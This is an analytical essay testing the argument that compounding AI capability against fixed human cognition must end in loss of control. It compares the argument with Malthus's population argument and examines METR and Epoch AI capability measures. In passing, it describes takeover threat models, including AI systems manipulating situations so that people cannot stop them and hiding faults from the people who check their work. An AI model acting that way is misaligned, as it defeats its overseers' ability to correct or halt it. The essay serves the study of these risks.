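# Compounding machine capability, fixed human cognition, and the argument from their divergence to loss of control

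## The argument and its model in Malthus

One common argument that people will lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) rests on a comparison of two rates of change. Machine capability, meaning what systems can do on stated tasks, compounds as hardware gets faster, algorithms get more efficient, and AI systems increasingly help with the research that produces their successors. Human cognition hardly changes, so the gap between the two will widen for as long as the compounding lasts. People who make this argument conclude that the gap must eventually become too wide for control, which here means people's lasting ability to set what a system does, notice when it does otherwise, and correct or stop it.

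The argument has the same structure as one the English cleric Thomas Robert Malthus published in 1798. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, he compared population growth with growth in the food supply and concluded that general poverty would follow. His argument is a good model because it is short enough to check line by line and can be tested against more than two centuries of evidence.

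### Malthus's two series

Malthus asked how fast population would grow if nothing held it back. He considered the whole earth, so that emigration would not complicate the sum, and supposed a starting population of a thousand million. He reckoned it would double every twenty-five years. He supposed that farmers could increase the world's food production by its starting amount every twenty-five years. He thought this assumption very generous, beyond anything human effort could achieve. If both quantities start at 1, the series run as follows.

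| Years elapsed | Population | Food | Population per unit of food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 225 | 512 | 10 | 51 |
| 300 | 4,096 | 13 | 315 |

The population series grows exponentially. The gain in each period is proportional to the level already reached, so the population multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. The formula is P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/25), where t counts years and P₀ is the starting population, and it gives growth of about 2.8% a year. Food grows linearly, gaining the same amount in every period, so F(t) = F₀ × (1 + t/25), where F₀ is the starting food supply. Its percentage growth therefore falls. The first step doubles the food supply, while the step from 13 to 14 times its starting level adds less than 8%.

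An exponential series always overtakes a linear one eventually, but the date depends on their starting sizes and growth rates. On Malthus's own figures, population pulls ahead of food within 50 years. If farmers could add ten times as much food in each period as he allowed, population would pull ahead within 150 years, and if they could add a hundred times as much, within 250. Each tenfold improvement in farming therefore delays the overtaking by about a century. Slower population growth delays it more. With Malthus's original food series and a population that doubles only every 250 years, population pulls ahead after nearly 1,500 years.

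The misery Malthus predicts depends on a third premise in addition to the two growth rates: people must eat, so each person needs a minimum amount of food. If the second series counted church organs instead of food, the same ratio of 4,096 to 13 would harm nobody. Malthus stated the need for food as the first of his two postulates, but it is so obvious that a reader can easily pass over it and attribute the whole result to the two growth rates.

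The third premise also means that the curves cannot diverge as far as the table shows. A population of 4,096 cannot live on food for 13, so the last row is impossible. Malthus knew this, and he offered the series to show what would happen if "the restraints to population were universally removed". In his theory, because people must eat, hunger and misery keep population close to the food supply.

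### How the prediction fared

Malthus's illustrative period of "two centuries and a quarter", counted from 1798, ended in 2023. By then, his series for unchecked growth would have brought the world's population to 512 billion. The actual figure is about 8.2 billion, or roughly three doublings instead of nine. Malthus expected something to check population, so the shortfall does not refute him, but there is evidence against his account of what the check would be.

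Malthus expected hunger to slow population growth. According to Our World in Data's *Global cereal production has grown much faster than population*, cereal output has risen 3.5-fold since 1961 and population 2.6-fold, which leaves about a third more cereal per person. Most of the increase came from higher yields rather than more land. Over roughly the same decades, population growth slowed from 2.1% a year in the 1960s to about 1% more recently, according to the advocacy site Human Progress. At the higher rate, population would double in 33 years, well short of Malthus's pace, and at the lower rate in about 70. Growth slowed while people were eating better, the opposite of what Malthus expected.

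The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, accepts Malthus's logic as inescapable but disputes his premises. Malthus wrote as Britain was entering the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and population grows very fast until birth rates fall too. He mistook the fast phase for the normal condition of mankind. So far, each society has gone through it only once, and birth rates have fallen as people grew richer and better educated. Devereaux cites an expected peak in world population of around 10.5 billion later this century, a number that farmers could already feed.

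The second weakness he finds is time. The theorem holds for curves that continue indefinitely, but farming societies have existed for a fairly short time; farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago. Before the transition, their populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better technique usually arrived before they reached the ceiling. This is the 1,500-year case from the arithmetic above, with such events occurring long before the curves meet.

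Malthus also treated population and food production as if neither affected the other until food ran short and people went hungry. In practice they interacted all along. Trade let regions specialise and so produce more. Farmers could feed people who weren't needed in the fields, and those people made pottery and metal tools, which became cheaper as more people made them. Denser and better-connected populations also spread disease, which sometimes cut their numbers sharply. Most important for the outcome, the prosperity that came with rising production lowered the birth rate, so population growth slowed even though food production had been the slower of the two to grow.

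Malthus's argument works better as a description of the past, though historians disagree about how much better. Cereal yields in England stayed at about 0.6 tonnes per hectare for centuries, according to Our World in Data's *Rising yields, falling hunger*, and for most of history more food led to more people rather than more food per person. Devereaux grants that such interactions occurred, citing the higher wages that followed the Black Death in Europe, but denies that they made all agrarian societies equally poor. If two families each eat 3,000 calories a day, the one in a plastered house with clean water from an aqueduct lives better than the one in a mud hut, but a calorie count doesn't measure the difference.

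Malthus's form of reasoning is valid, so an argument with the same form and true premises would establish its conclusion. His case shows what to check in such an argument: whether a growth rate comes from a passing phase, whether the trends last long enough for the conclusion to follow, and whether each trend affects the other.

### Butler and Hawking

The version about machines is older than the electronic computer. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter that the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863, Samuel Butler compared the simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. He contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machines with "the slow progress of the animal and vegetable kingdom", and wrote that it was "simply a question of time" before machines held real supremacy over the world. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant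 this, since he went on to recommend the immediate destruction of every machine.

Butler imagined people gradually becoming servants of machines rather than being outwitted by them. Each year more people would spend their lives tending and improving machines, until they could no longer give the machines up and no longer wished to. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would depend on people for fuel, repair and reproduction.

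Nine years later he put the contrast into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about an imaginary country whose people have destroyed their machines after reading a treatise against them. The treatise's fictional writer fears what machines will become more than existing ones, because of "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He also considers whether people might keep up. Perhaps children will one day learn the differential calculus from their mothers and nurses, as they now learn to speak, but he thinks this improbable: "we cannot calculate on any corresponding advance in man's intellectual or physical powers". He briefly considers whether people might rule stronger machines by moral influence, but rejects the idea because he would not trust any machine's moral sense.

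Butler described machines as improving rapidly but gave no rate. In the twentieth century, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might act too slowly to stop a fast machine. In a 2001 interview with the German magazine *Focus*, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave figures for both machines and humans.

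Newspapers garbled what Hawking said, which had been translated from English into German and back. In *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I.*, which AP carried on 1 September, he contrasted "our intellect" with computers that double their performance every 18 months. *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (Paton Walsh, 2001), published in the *Observer* the next day, gave the doubling time as one month. Both reports led with a call for genetic engineering, as did Carrell's (2001) report for the *Independent*, *Hawking*.

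KurzweilAI.net then asked Hawking for his original text, which Angelica (2001) printed in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. Hawking had written that genetic engineering could improve the human race, but slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code. "By contrast," he wrote, "computers double their speed and memories every 18 months." He saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over", and he urged direct connections between brains and computers as the more urgent remedy.

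All three newspapers reported Hawking as saying that genetic engineering could improve people, but only by a long process. They left out his estimate of the wait, which the correction gives as about 18 years, the time a child takes to grow up. At Hawking's rate of one doubling every 18 months, computers would double twelve times in those years, a 4,096-fold increase. Malthus's unchecked population happens to grow by the same factor in 300 years.

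Hawking repeated the contrast in 2014. In the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he tied the 18-month doubling to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He added that people, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

### The argument in numbered steps

With its parts separated, the argument runs as follows.

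1. Machine capability compounds: each period's gain is proportional to the level already reached, or larger. (The growth premise.)
2. Human cognition stays the same, or nearly so, over the same period. (The fixity premise.)
3. Therefore the gap between machine capability and human capability widens without limit. (Divergence.)
4. People can control a system only while its capability exceeds theirs by no more than some limit. (The matching premise.)
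5. Therefore, at some point, people lose control of the machines.

Steps 3 and 5 are inferences, and the other three are premises. Step 3 follows from the first two premises by the same arithmetic as in Malthus, but more easily. In Malthus, food supply also grew, so population had to grow exponentially to outpace it. If human cognition is fixed, even linear growth in machine capability opens an unlimited gap. With compounding growth, the argument still holds if human cognition improves slowly, and the gap becomes large sooner.

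Suppose, purely for illustration, that machine and human capability start level on some scale, that machine capability doubles every 18 months, and that control fails once machines reach a thousand times the human level. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 15 years. If the limit is a million times the human level, it takes 30 years. If machines instead gained an amount equal to the human level every 18 months, they would take about 1,500 years to reach even the thousandfold limit. With compounding, then, a defender of the argument needs there to be a limit but hardly needs to know where it lies, since a thousandfold error moves the date by only 15 years.

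The argument therefore depends on its fourth step, which attaches a consequence to the ratio of machine capability to human cognition, as "people must eat" attaches one to the ratio of population to food in Malthus. Steps 1 to 3 describe only a growing gap, and a person can accept all three and still expect a good outcome.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did so within days of the *Focus* interview. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, called Hawking's view of accelerating machine intelligence "essentially on target". He was more pessimistic than Hawking about improving human cognition, arguing that a DNA-based brain would always be extremely slow and limited compared with what AI could become, even with genetic engineering. Yet he denied that strong AI was therefore something to avoid, and thought people could shape it to reflect human values. Part of his optimism came from the prospect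 of joining brains to machines, which would weaken the premise that human cognition is fixed. But he expected even that to keep people level with machines for only a couple of decades, after which the biological part of a combined mind would become trivial.

The two linking premises do not have the same standing, however. Everyone knows that people die without food, and roughly how much each person needs. Nobody has measured a limit beyond which a more capable system escapes control. The dependence also runs the other way. Malthus's population needs food, so the slower quantity restrains the faster one and the gap stays closed. In the machine argument nothing in the premises makes capability depend on people's ability to control it, so the gap can open all the way, and the harm comes from its being open. (Butler's machines did depend on people, for fuel and repair, and he thought that this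 would protect people from ill treatment without keeping them in charge.)

Writers who use the argument usually leave out the matching premise. Butler's letter goes from the rapid progress of machines to their supremacy with only a sketch of growing servitude in between. Hawking's 2001 text goes from doubling times in one sentence to computers that "take over" in the next. His 2014 phrase "couldn't compete" comes closer to supplying the premise, but it assumes that people and computers would be competitors, and a tool that outperforms its owner need not be the owner's competitor.

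Arguments about AI often leave premises unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker had left at least one premise unstated. Speakers stated 95% of their forecasts openly but left about a third of their causal claims implicit. This fits an argument that states its growth premise, which is a forecast, but not its matching premise, which is mostly a causal claim. The evidence is only suggestive, because Koçak and colleagues did not look for the matching premise in particular, and their models had to infer each missing premise by assuming that the speaker was coherent.

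One recent entry in *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, draws the link by analogy with animals. Humans dominate other animals mainly through superior cognitive abilities, and AI will surpass humans in those abilities, so humans will lose control over the future. The entry also records two objections. Insects live almost everywhere without much intelligence, so dominance among animals does not obviously track intelligence. And a calculator beats every human at sums without dominating anyone, so the argument needs to specify which abilities count.

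*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (AI Impacts, 2024), by Katja Grace and two co-authors, gives a more detailed version, where "x-risk" means existential risk. It replaces the bare limit with two routes to loss of control. In the first, people will hand most decisions to AI systems wherever competence matters, much as they may soon find it a disadvantage to drive their own cars. In the second, AI systems will often be able to take decisions that nobody handed to them, because their superior judgement will let them manipulate the situation. It also notes, as an objection to both routes, that people do not generally become disempowered by owning software that is far better than they are at its job.

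The observation weakens the case for the first route more than the case for the second. A passenger who lets the car drive keeps control as long as she can notice a wrong turn and stop the car, so delegation ends control only if something also removes that ability. The second route concerns systems that could prevent her from stopping the car. Ordinary software cannot manipulate its owner, so it provides little evidence about such systems.

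## What it means to say that the gap is growing

People who say that the gap between machines and humans is growing may mean any of four things: that machines have passed the human level on some measure, that the difference between the two scores is increasing, that the ratio between them is increasing, or that the gap is widening at a faster rate. Some of these can be true while others are false, and the conclusion about loss of control depends on fewer of them than its defenders tend to assume.

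### Crossing a line and pulling away from it

Suppose people always score 100 on some test, while four machines start at 10 and improve in different ways. The first gains 10 points a year. The second and third approach ceilings of 90 and 150, each closing half the remaining distance every two years. The fourth doubles its score every two years.

| Years | Gains 10 a year | Ceiling of 90 | Ceiling of 150 | Doubles every two years |
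| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 60 | 76 | 125 | 57 |
| 10 | 110 | 88 | 146 | 320 |
| 20 | 210 | 89.9 | 149.9 | 10,240 |
| 40 | 410 | just under 90 | just under 150 | 10.5 million |

The machine with a ceiling of 150 passes people first, after about three years, although its score never reaches one and a half times theirs. The doubling machine takes between six and seven years, and the steady one takes nine. Passing people is therefore no evidence of exponential growth. The machine with a ceiling of 90 never passes people, even though it improves every year forever.

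The machines differ more in what happens afterwards. The steady machine's lead over people grows by 10 points every year, without limit. The machine with a ceiling of 150 never leads by more than 50 points. Only the doubling machine accelerates, in the sense that it gains more points each year than the year before. Its percentage growth stays the same, and would rise only if the doubling time shortened.

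If people improve too, the difference between machine and human scores can move in the opposite direction from their ratio. If a machine's score rises from 10 to 100 while the human score rises from 5 to 80, the machine's lead grows from 5 points to 20, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.25.

The limit in the matching premise is higher than the human level, and a machine can cross it in the same ways. The steady machine eventually passes any level, while the machine with a ceiling of 150 never passes 150. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that no ceiling lies below the limit, but not that growth is exponential. Whether growth is exponential mainly affects how much notice people get.

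### How much warning exponential growth gives

A quantity that doubles every four months and stands at 1% of some threshold will reach the threshold in about 27 months, because it needs log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. In general, the time left is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(threshold ÷ present level). With two years to go, the quantity is at less than 2% of the threshold. With one year to go it is at 12.5%, and it goes from 50% to 100% in the last four months. A quantity that grew from 1% to 100% over the same 27 months by the same amount each month would be past the halfway mark with a year to go.

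The physicist Albert Bartlett used to make this point with bacteria that fill a bottle at noon, having doubled every minute. At five to twelve the bottle is still 97% empty. Toback, in *The AI Bottle*, applies the image to AI and warns that by the time everyone can see the problem, the time to deal with it has gone. (The 3.4-month doubling time he gives for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an old one, which OpenAI researchers measured for 2012 to 2018.)

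The warning is sound as arithmetic, but Bartlett knew the size of his bottle, whereas the threshold here is uncertain. At one doubling every four months, an eightfold error about the threshold changes the date of reaching it by a year. The growth is also less surprising to anyone who counts doublings, because they see 6.6 equal steps and can tell at every point how many remain.

"One per cent of the threshold" is meaningful only for a quantity with a true zero and a unit, and it isn't obvious that capability has both.

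### Kinds of scale, and what a logarithm does

The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished several kinds of measurement scale in 1946. Three of them matter here.

| Scale | What the numbers carry | Example | What they can show about a gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Order only | Places in a race | One side has passed the other |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences; the zero is arbitrary | Degrees Celsius | The difference is widening, or widening faster |
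| Ratio | Order, differences and a true zero | Minutes, tonnes, numbers of people | The ratio is widening |

A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68° and 50°. But a ten-degree difference is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. In a race, the runner in first place may have won by a second or by an hour.

The numbers on an ordinal scale can be replaced with any others in the same order, such as their logarithms. If x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, then log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T. Taking the logarithm therefore turns exponential growth into a straight line that rises by one unit every doubling time, without any change in the machines.

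Other replacements can even put a limit on the gap. If each score x in the first table becomes x ÷ (x + 100), people score 0.5 and the doubling machine rises from 0.09 to 0.36, 0.76 and then 0.99. The machine still passes people on the same day, but its lead can never exceed 0.5, whereas with the original scores it grew without limit.

This objection does not apply to Malthus's argument about population. One could take the logarithm of population too, but Malthus cared about hunger, and twice as many people eat twice as much food, so a plain count of people is the right scale. Nobody has shown that any consequence determines the right unit of intelligence in this way.

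Writers sometimes give the gap a unit anyway. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, equate an IQ of 1,000 with a million times human problem-solving capacity, and conclude that people would then make up 0.0001% of the total. IQ scores don't support this calculation. Testers set the average at 100 and score people by how far they are from it, usually with 15 points to a standard deviation. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare with. The scale also has no true zero, so an IQ of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 100, and no rule converts 900 extra points into a factor of a million.

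### Two measures built on the same curve

The two best-known measures of general progress in AI show the logarithm at work. One is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anything from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the typical time of those who succeeded became the task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

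p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task whose length equals h, its time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

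The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. The group combines results from 41 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, and works out which are harder from the results of models tested on several of them. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if they have hardly any tests in common. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of the same family, in which a model's expected score depends on C − D, its position on the index minus the benchmark's difficulty.

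In Epoch AI's formula, C plays the same role as log h in METR's. METR converts log h back into minutes, while Epoch AI leaves C as it is. This largely explains why METR's chart curves upwards and Epoch AI's is closer to a straight line. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from March 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025, illustrate the difference.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon, 2026 task set | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 times, or 5.9 doublings |
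| Time horizon, 2025 task set | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 26 times, or 4.7 doublings |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the 2026 horizon | 1.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 more |
| ECI | 125.8 | 150 | 24.2 points more |

Each doubling of METR's time horizon corresponds to about 4 points on the ECI with the newer task set and about 5 with the older one, which is the figure Epoch AI gave when it launched the index. Publishing the logarithm of the horizon would turn METR's exponential into a straight line, and publishing 2^(C/4), where C is the ECI score, would turn Epoch AI's line into an exponential.

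Measured by the success rate on a single task, the same progress levels off, even while the model's horizon grows exponentially. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's horizon at 80% reliability is about a fifth of its horizon at 50%, which puts β at roughly 0.86. If a model has a 50% chance of completing a task, doubling its horizon raises that chance to 65%, and further doublings raise it by less each time, to 77%, 86% and 92%.

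The horizons in the table come from METR's (2026) January update, which enlarged the task set, and are already slightly out of date. In March, METR (2026) corrected a fitting mistake that had made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's did not change, the difference between them would shrink from 5.9 doublings to 5.6. After the correction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

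Kwa and colleagues single out a horizon of one working month (167 hours) as a point at which AI might transform society. GPT-4 was at 0.03% of that threshold, GPT-5 at 2% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 7%. According to METR's January figures, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the warning time between Claude Opus 4.6's 7% and the threshold would be about 16 months.

METR's January figures are also relevant to the fourth claim, that the gap is growing faster over time. The horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. But a reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes of trend to the same data, including one that levels off. All four fitted equally well, but their forecasts differ. With plain exponential growth, the horizon passes 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033,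 and with a quadratic trend it could do so as early as mid-2028. I consider the acceleration possible but unproven.

METR's measure has an advantage over the ECI because minutes are a real unit with a true zero. An eight-hour task takes a person twice as long as a four-hour one, but readers of the chart go wrong when they infer from this that it is twice as hard. Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so that a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but calls single values meaningless by themselves. That makes it an interval scale, so its scores can't be used to say that GPT-5 is 19% more capable than GPT-4.

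Even the ranking of models with similar horizons can be unreliable. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better performance than its real one. Its fitted horizon still fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

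### Where the human line would go

Neither measure comes with the flat human line that the argument needs.

METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take people, so no single point on it represents the human level. If people could complete a task of any length given enough time, their time horizon would be infinite, and no machine with a finite horizon could pass them. In practice, people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at METR's two sets of longer tasks, although METR (2026) notes that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

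One proposal is to compare human and machine success rates directly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, by the same writer, reports that figure, which is over 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5 but warns readers not to take it at face value. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon would be 35.9 minutes. The measure is this fragile because the human and machine success curves are almost parallel, so a small shift in one greatly changes where they meet.

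Yet the same change in the human baseline, which altered the size of the gap by a factor of about twelve billion, moved the writer's estimate of when models reach human level only from early 2026 to late 2026. One forum analysis can't establish how robust such dates are in general, but it suggests that the date when models reach human level is easier to estimate than the size of the gap.

The gap also depends on which people the machines are compared with. When METR tested people on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A line drawn for maintainers would therefore be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings away from one drawn for contractors. At 131 days a doubling, the machines would cross the two lines 10 to 18 months apart.

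The ECI includes no human results. Because its scores have no anchor in the real world, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds human results to the framework behind it. This helps, but people find some visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions very hard, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single line for human ability will therefore be wrong about one of these kinds of task, wherever it is placed.

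Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that comparisons with "human level" often rest on a narrow group of people. They propose scales on which each level stands for a probability of success in the whole world population. These scales would give "human level" a definite meaning, but they would not measure how far a machine had gone beyond people, because the share of people who succeed stays at zero once a task is too hard for anyone. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the more modest request that evaluators collect human results more rigorously and report their methods openly.

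### Measures tied to consequences

A defender of the growth premise can reply that none of this matters much in practice. A firm choosing between an engineer and an AI system doesn't need a unit of intelligence, because it can compare the cost of a finished job, and dollars have a true zero. A chess player can look at who wins. Both measures have a human baseline, either a person's fee or an even score against a named opponent, and neither depends on how ability is scaled.

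This is the best answer to the problem of units, and it can show who is ahead, but it doesn't restore exponential growth. Say a contractor charges $1,200 for a job. An AI system attempts the same job for $20, an engineer spends $100 of her time checking each attempt, and half the attempts succeed. A finished job then costs ($20 + $100) ÷ 0.5, or $240, so using the machine is cheaper than hiring the contractor. Now let the price of an attempt halve ten times, to about two cents. A finished job still costs about $200. Although the machine's work is about a thousand times cheaper, the job is only a sixth cheaper, because most of its cost was human checking.

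METR likewise says that doubling the horizon, its own measure, doesn't double the amount of work that firms can automate. A system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out. Some jobs are also worth automating only at success rates above 98%, and a 50% horizon gives little idea of when systems will reach that rate.

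The Elo scale used in chess is also logarithmic, with a 400-point lead corresponding to odds of ten to one. A player who gains points steadily therefore multiplies her odds of winning, while her win rate levels off below 100%. Measures tied to different consequences may disagree. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it. In METR's note, the author writes that he expected price to track the hours a job takes and still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

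The larger argument is about loss of control, which neither cost nor win rate measures. If a system's capability doubles when measured in minutes of human work, the difficulty of controlling it doesn't necessarily double too. The growth premise and the matching premise have to use the same scale, but writers who take the growth premise from METR's chart seldom say how to express the matching premise on that chart's scale.

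### A growth premise without a unit

One version of the growth premise is that machines now do better than a stated group of people on a growing list of named tasks, under stated conditions. This version survives any change of scale. Taking logarithms, or compressing the whole scale between 0 and 1, transforms the machine's score and the human score in the same way, so the date on which the machine's score passed the human score doesn't change.

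METR's results include crossings of this kind. RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks whose pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. On a task that involves training a small chat model by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers), Claude Opus 4.5 never reached the pass mark, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached it every time. On three other tasks, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Because RE-Bench is public, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on the tasks, and Anthropic said it had not.

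A list of this sort includes details that a headline figure omits. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traces almost all of the difference to RE-Bench, so a handful of crossings in one kind of work adds nearly five hours to the headline figure. A list can also include failures. In January 2026, METR reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, and put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

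The restated premise still supports a forecast, since past trends give some idea of which tasks machines will overtake people at next and roughly when. But it no longer supports the claim that the gap widens without limit at every task. The list of tasks at which machines outperform people can grow for ever and still omit a particular one, just as the machine with a ceiling of 90 improves for ever and never reaches 100. To argue from this premise to loss of control, a defender has to name the tasks that matter for it, such as hiding a fault from the person who checks the work, and give reasons to expect machines to overtake people at those tasks.

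## Growth from hardware, spending and better algorithms

Forecasts of machine capability usually start from inputs such as chips, dollars and months of training. These are easier to measure than capability because they have units and true zeros.

### How the inputs multiply

Since 2020, developers have increased the compute they use to train leading language models about fivefold each year (90% confidence interval: four to six), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. They did this by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. Most of the growth came from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year.

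Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less compute. If a model that needed three million chip-hours last year needs one million this year, algorithms have improved threefold. A developer who also has five times the compute can do what would have taken 15 times the compute with last year's methods. Researchers call the product of compute and algorithmic improvement "effective compute".

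Threefold a year is an older estimate. In December 2025, Epoch AI's central estimate was sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no gain) | 5 times | 125 times |
| 3 | 15 times | 3,375 times |
| 6 | 30 times | 27,000 times |
| 50 | 250 times | 15.6 million times |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the range for algorithms. Moving from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's interval for training compute raises a year's growth by half, while doing the same with its range for algorithms multiplies a year's growth by 50 and three years' growth by 125,000.

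Multiplying compute growth by algorithmic gains also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. If some methods help large models much more than small ones, part of the gain from algorithms depends on the growth in compute and would shrink if that growth stopped. But effective compute has compounded even on the lowest figure, so the claim that the inputs grow exponentially doesn't depend on the disputed estimate.

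### From compute to capability

The growth premise is about capability, and exponential growth in an input doesn't guarantee exponential growth in the output. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the connection for early models. They used the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Lower is better. When they balanced model size and data well, loss fell as a power of compute:

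L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, loss would fall by about 13% a year, and each year's fall would be smaller in absolute terms than the last.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most new compute into larger models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found instead that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same compute, because Chinchilla had trained on far more text.

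They also included a floor in their formula, because some of any text is unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. By their figures, ten times Chinchilla's compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 30%, but the total would fall by only 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86.

A 4% fall in loss can still matter a great deal, partly because loss is an average over every token. Almost any model can predict the word after "the United States of", so improvement has to come mostly from harder tokens, such as the step that makes a proof work.

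Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one uncorrected mistake ruins a task, and a model makes such a mistake on 1% of steps. It completes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. If its error rate halves, it succeeds 8% of the time, and after two more halvings, 29% and then 54%. Each halving also doubles the length of task it can complete half the time, with the first raising it from 69 steps to 138. Equal percentage cuts in the error rate therefore produce exponential growth in task length, so the time horizons of successive models can grow exponentially while their loss falls slowly.

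Task length has grown faster than falling loss alone would predict, however. If the error rate fell in proportion to the part of the loss above the floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, task length would double about every 20 months. METR's slowest estimate is a doubling about every seven months. Either the errors that spoil long tasks fall faster than average loss, or something besides better text prediction contributes to the growth.

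Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up the growth in capability. Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without this training. A developer who extrapolated the older trend would have badly underestimated this rise, even though training compute kept growing at nearly the same rate.

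### The trends in 2026

METR's estimates of how quickly the time horizon doubles depend mostly on where the trend starts. They range from seven months for models since 2019, which Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025, to 89 days for models since 2024. The forum analysis *METR Time Horizons* puts the later pace at a doubling every three and a half months, or tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. In a three-year forecast, doubling every 196 days (METR's January figure for the whole period) multiplies the horizon by about 48, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 5,000.

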